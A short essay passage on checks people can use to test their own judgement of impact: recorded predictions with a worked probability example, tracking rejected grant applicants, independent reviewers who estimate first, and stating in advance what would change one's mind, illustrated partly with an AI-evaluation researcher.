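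### Checks a person can apply

People are poor judges of their own motives, so it is more useful to set up checks that work whatever the motive is. The simplest is to write predictions down in advance. Suppose a grant-maker funds 25 projects and gives each a 40% chance of producing a tool that someone outside the movement uses within two years. She should expect about ten successes. If her estimates were right and the projects were independent, the chance of three or fewer successes would be about 1 in 400. So if only three succeed, she was almost certainly too optimistic.

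This tests her judgement of projects but not her contribution, because some projects might have succeeded without her. She can learn more by also following the applicants she narrowly rejected. If eight out of ten found money elsewhere and did the work anyway, the projects she funded might well have gone ahead without her too.

Outside reviewers are most useful if they don't depend on the person they are reviewing for money or friendship, and if they give their own estimate before they see hers. Reviewers who see her number first are likely to adjust it slightly instead of asking whether it makes sense. She should also ask them where she might have more influence than she thinks, since people can underestimate their influence too.

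People can also say beforehand what would change their minds. A researcher who tests AI models for dangerous abilities might write that she will look for other work if, by the end of 2028, no company has delayed or changed a release because of such a test. If she then finds a good reason to stay, her colleagues can see that the reason is new. A critic can also say in advance what would persuade him that her work had helped.
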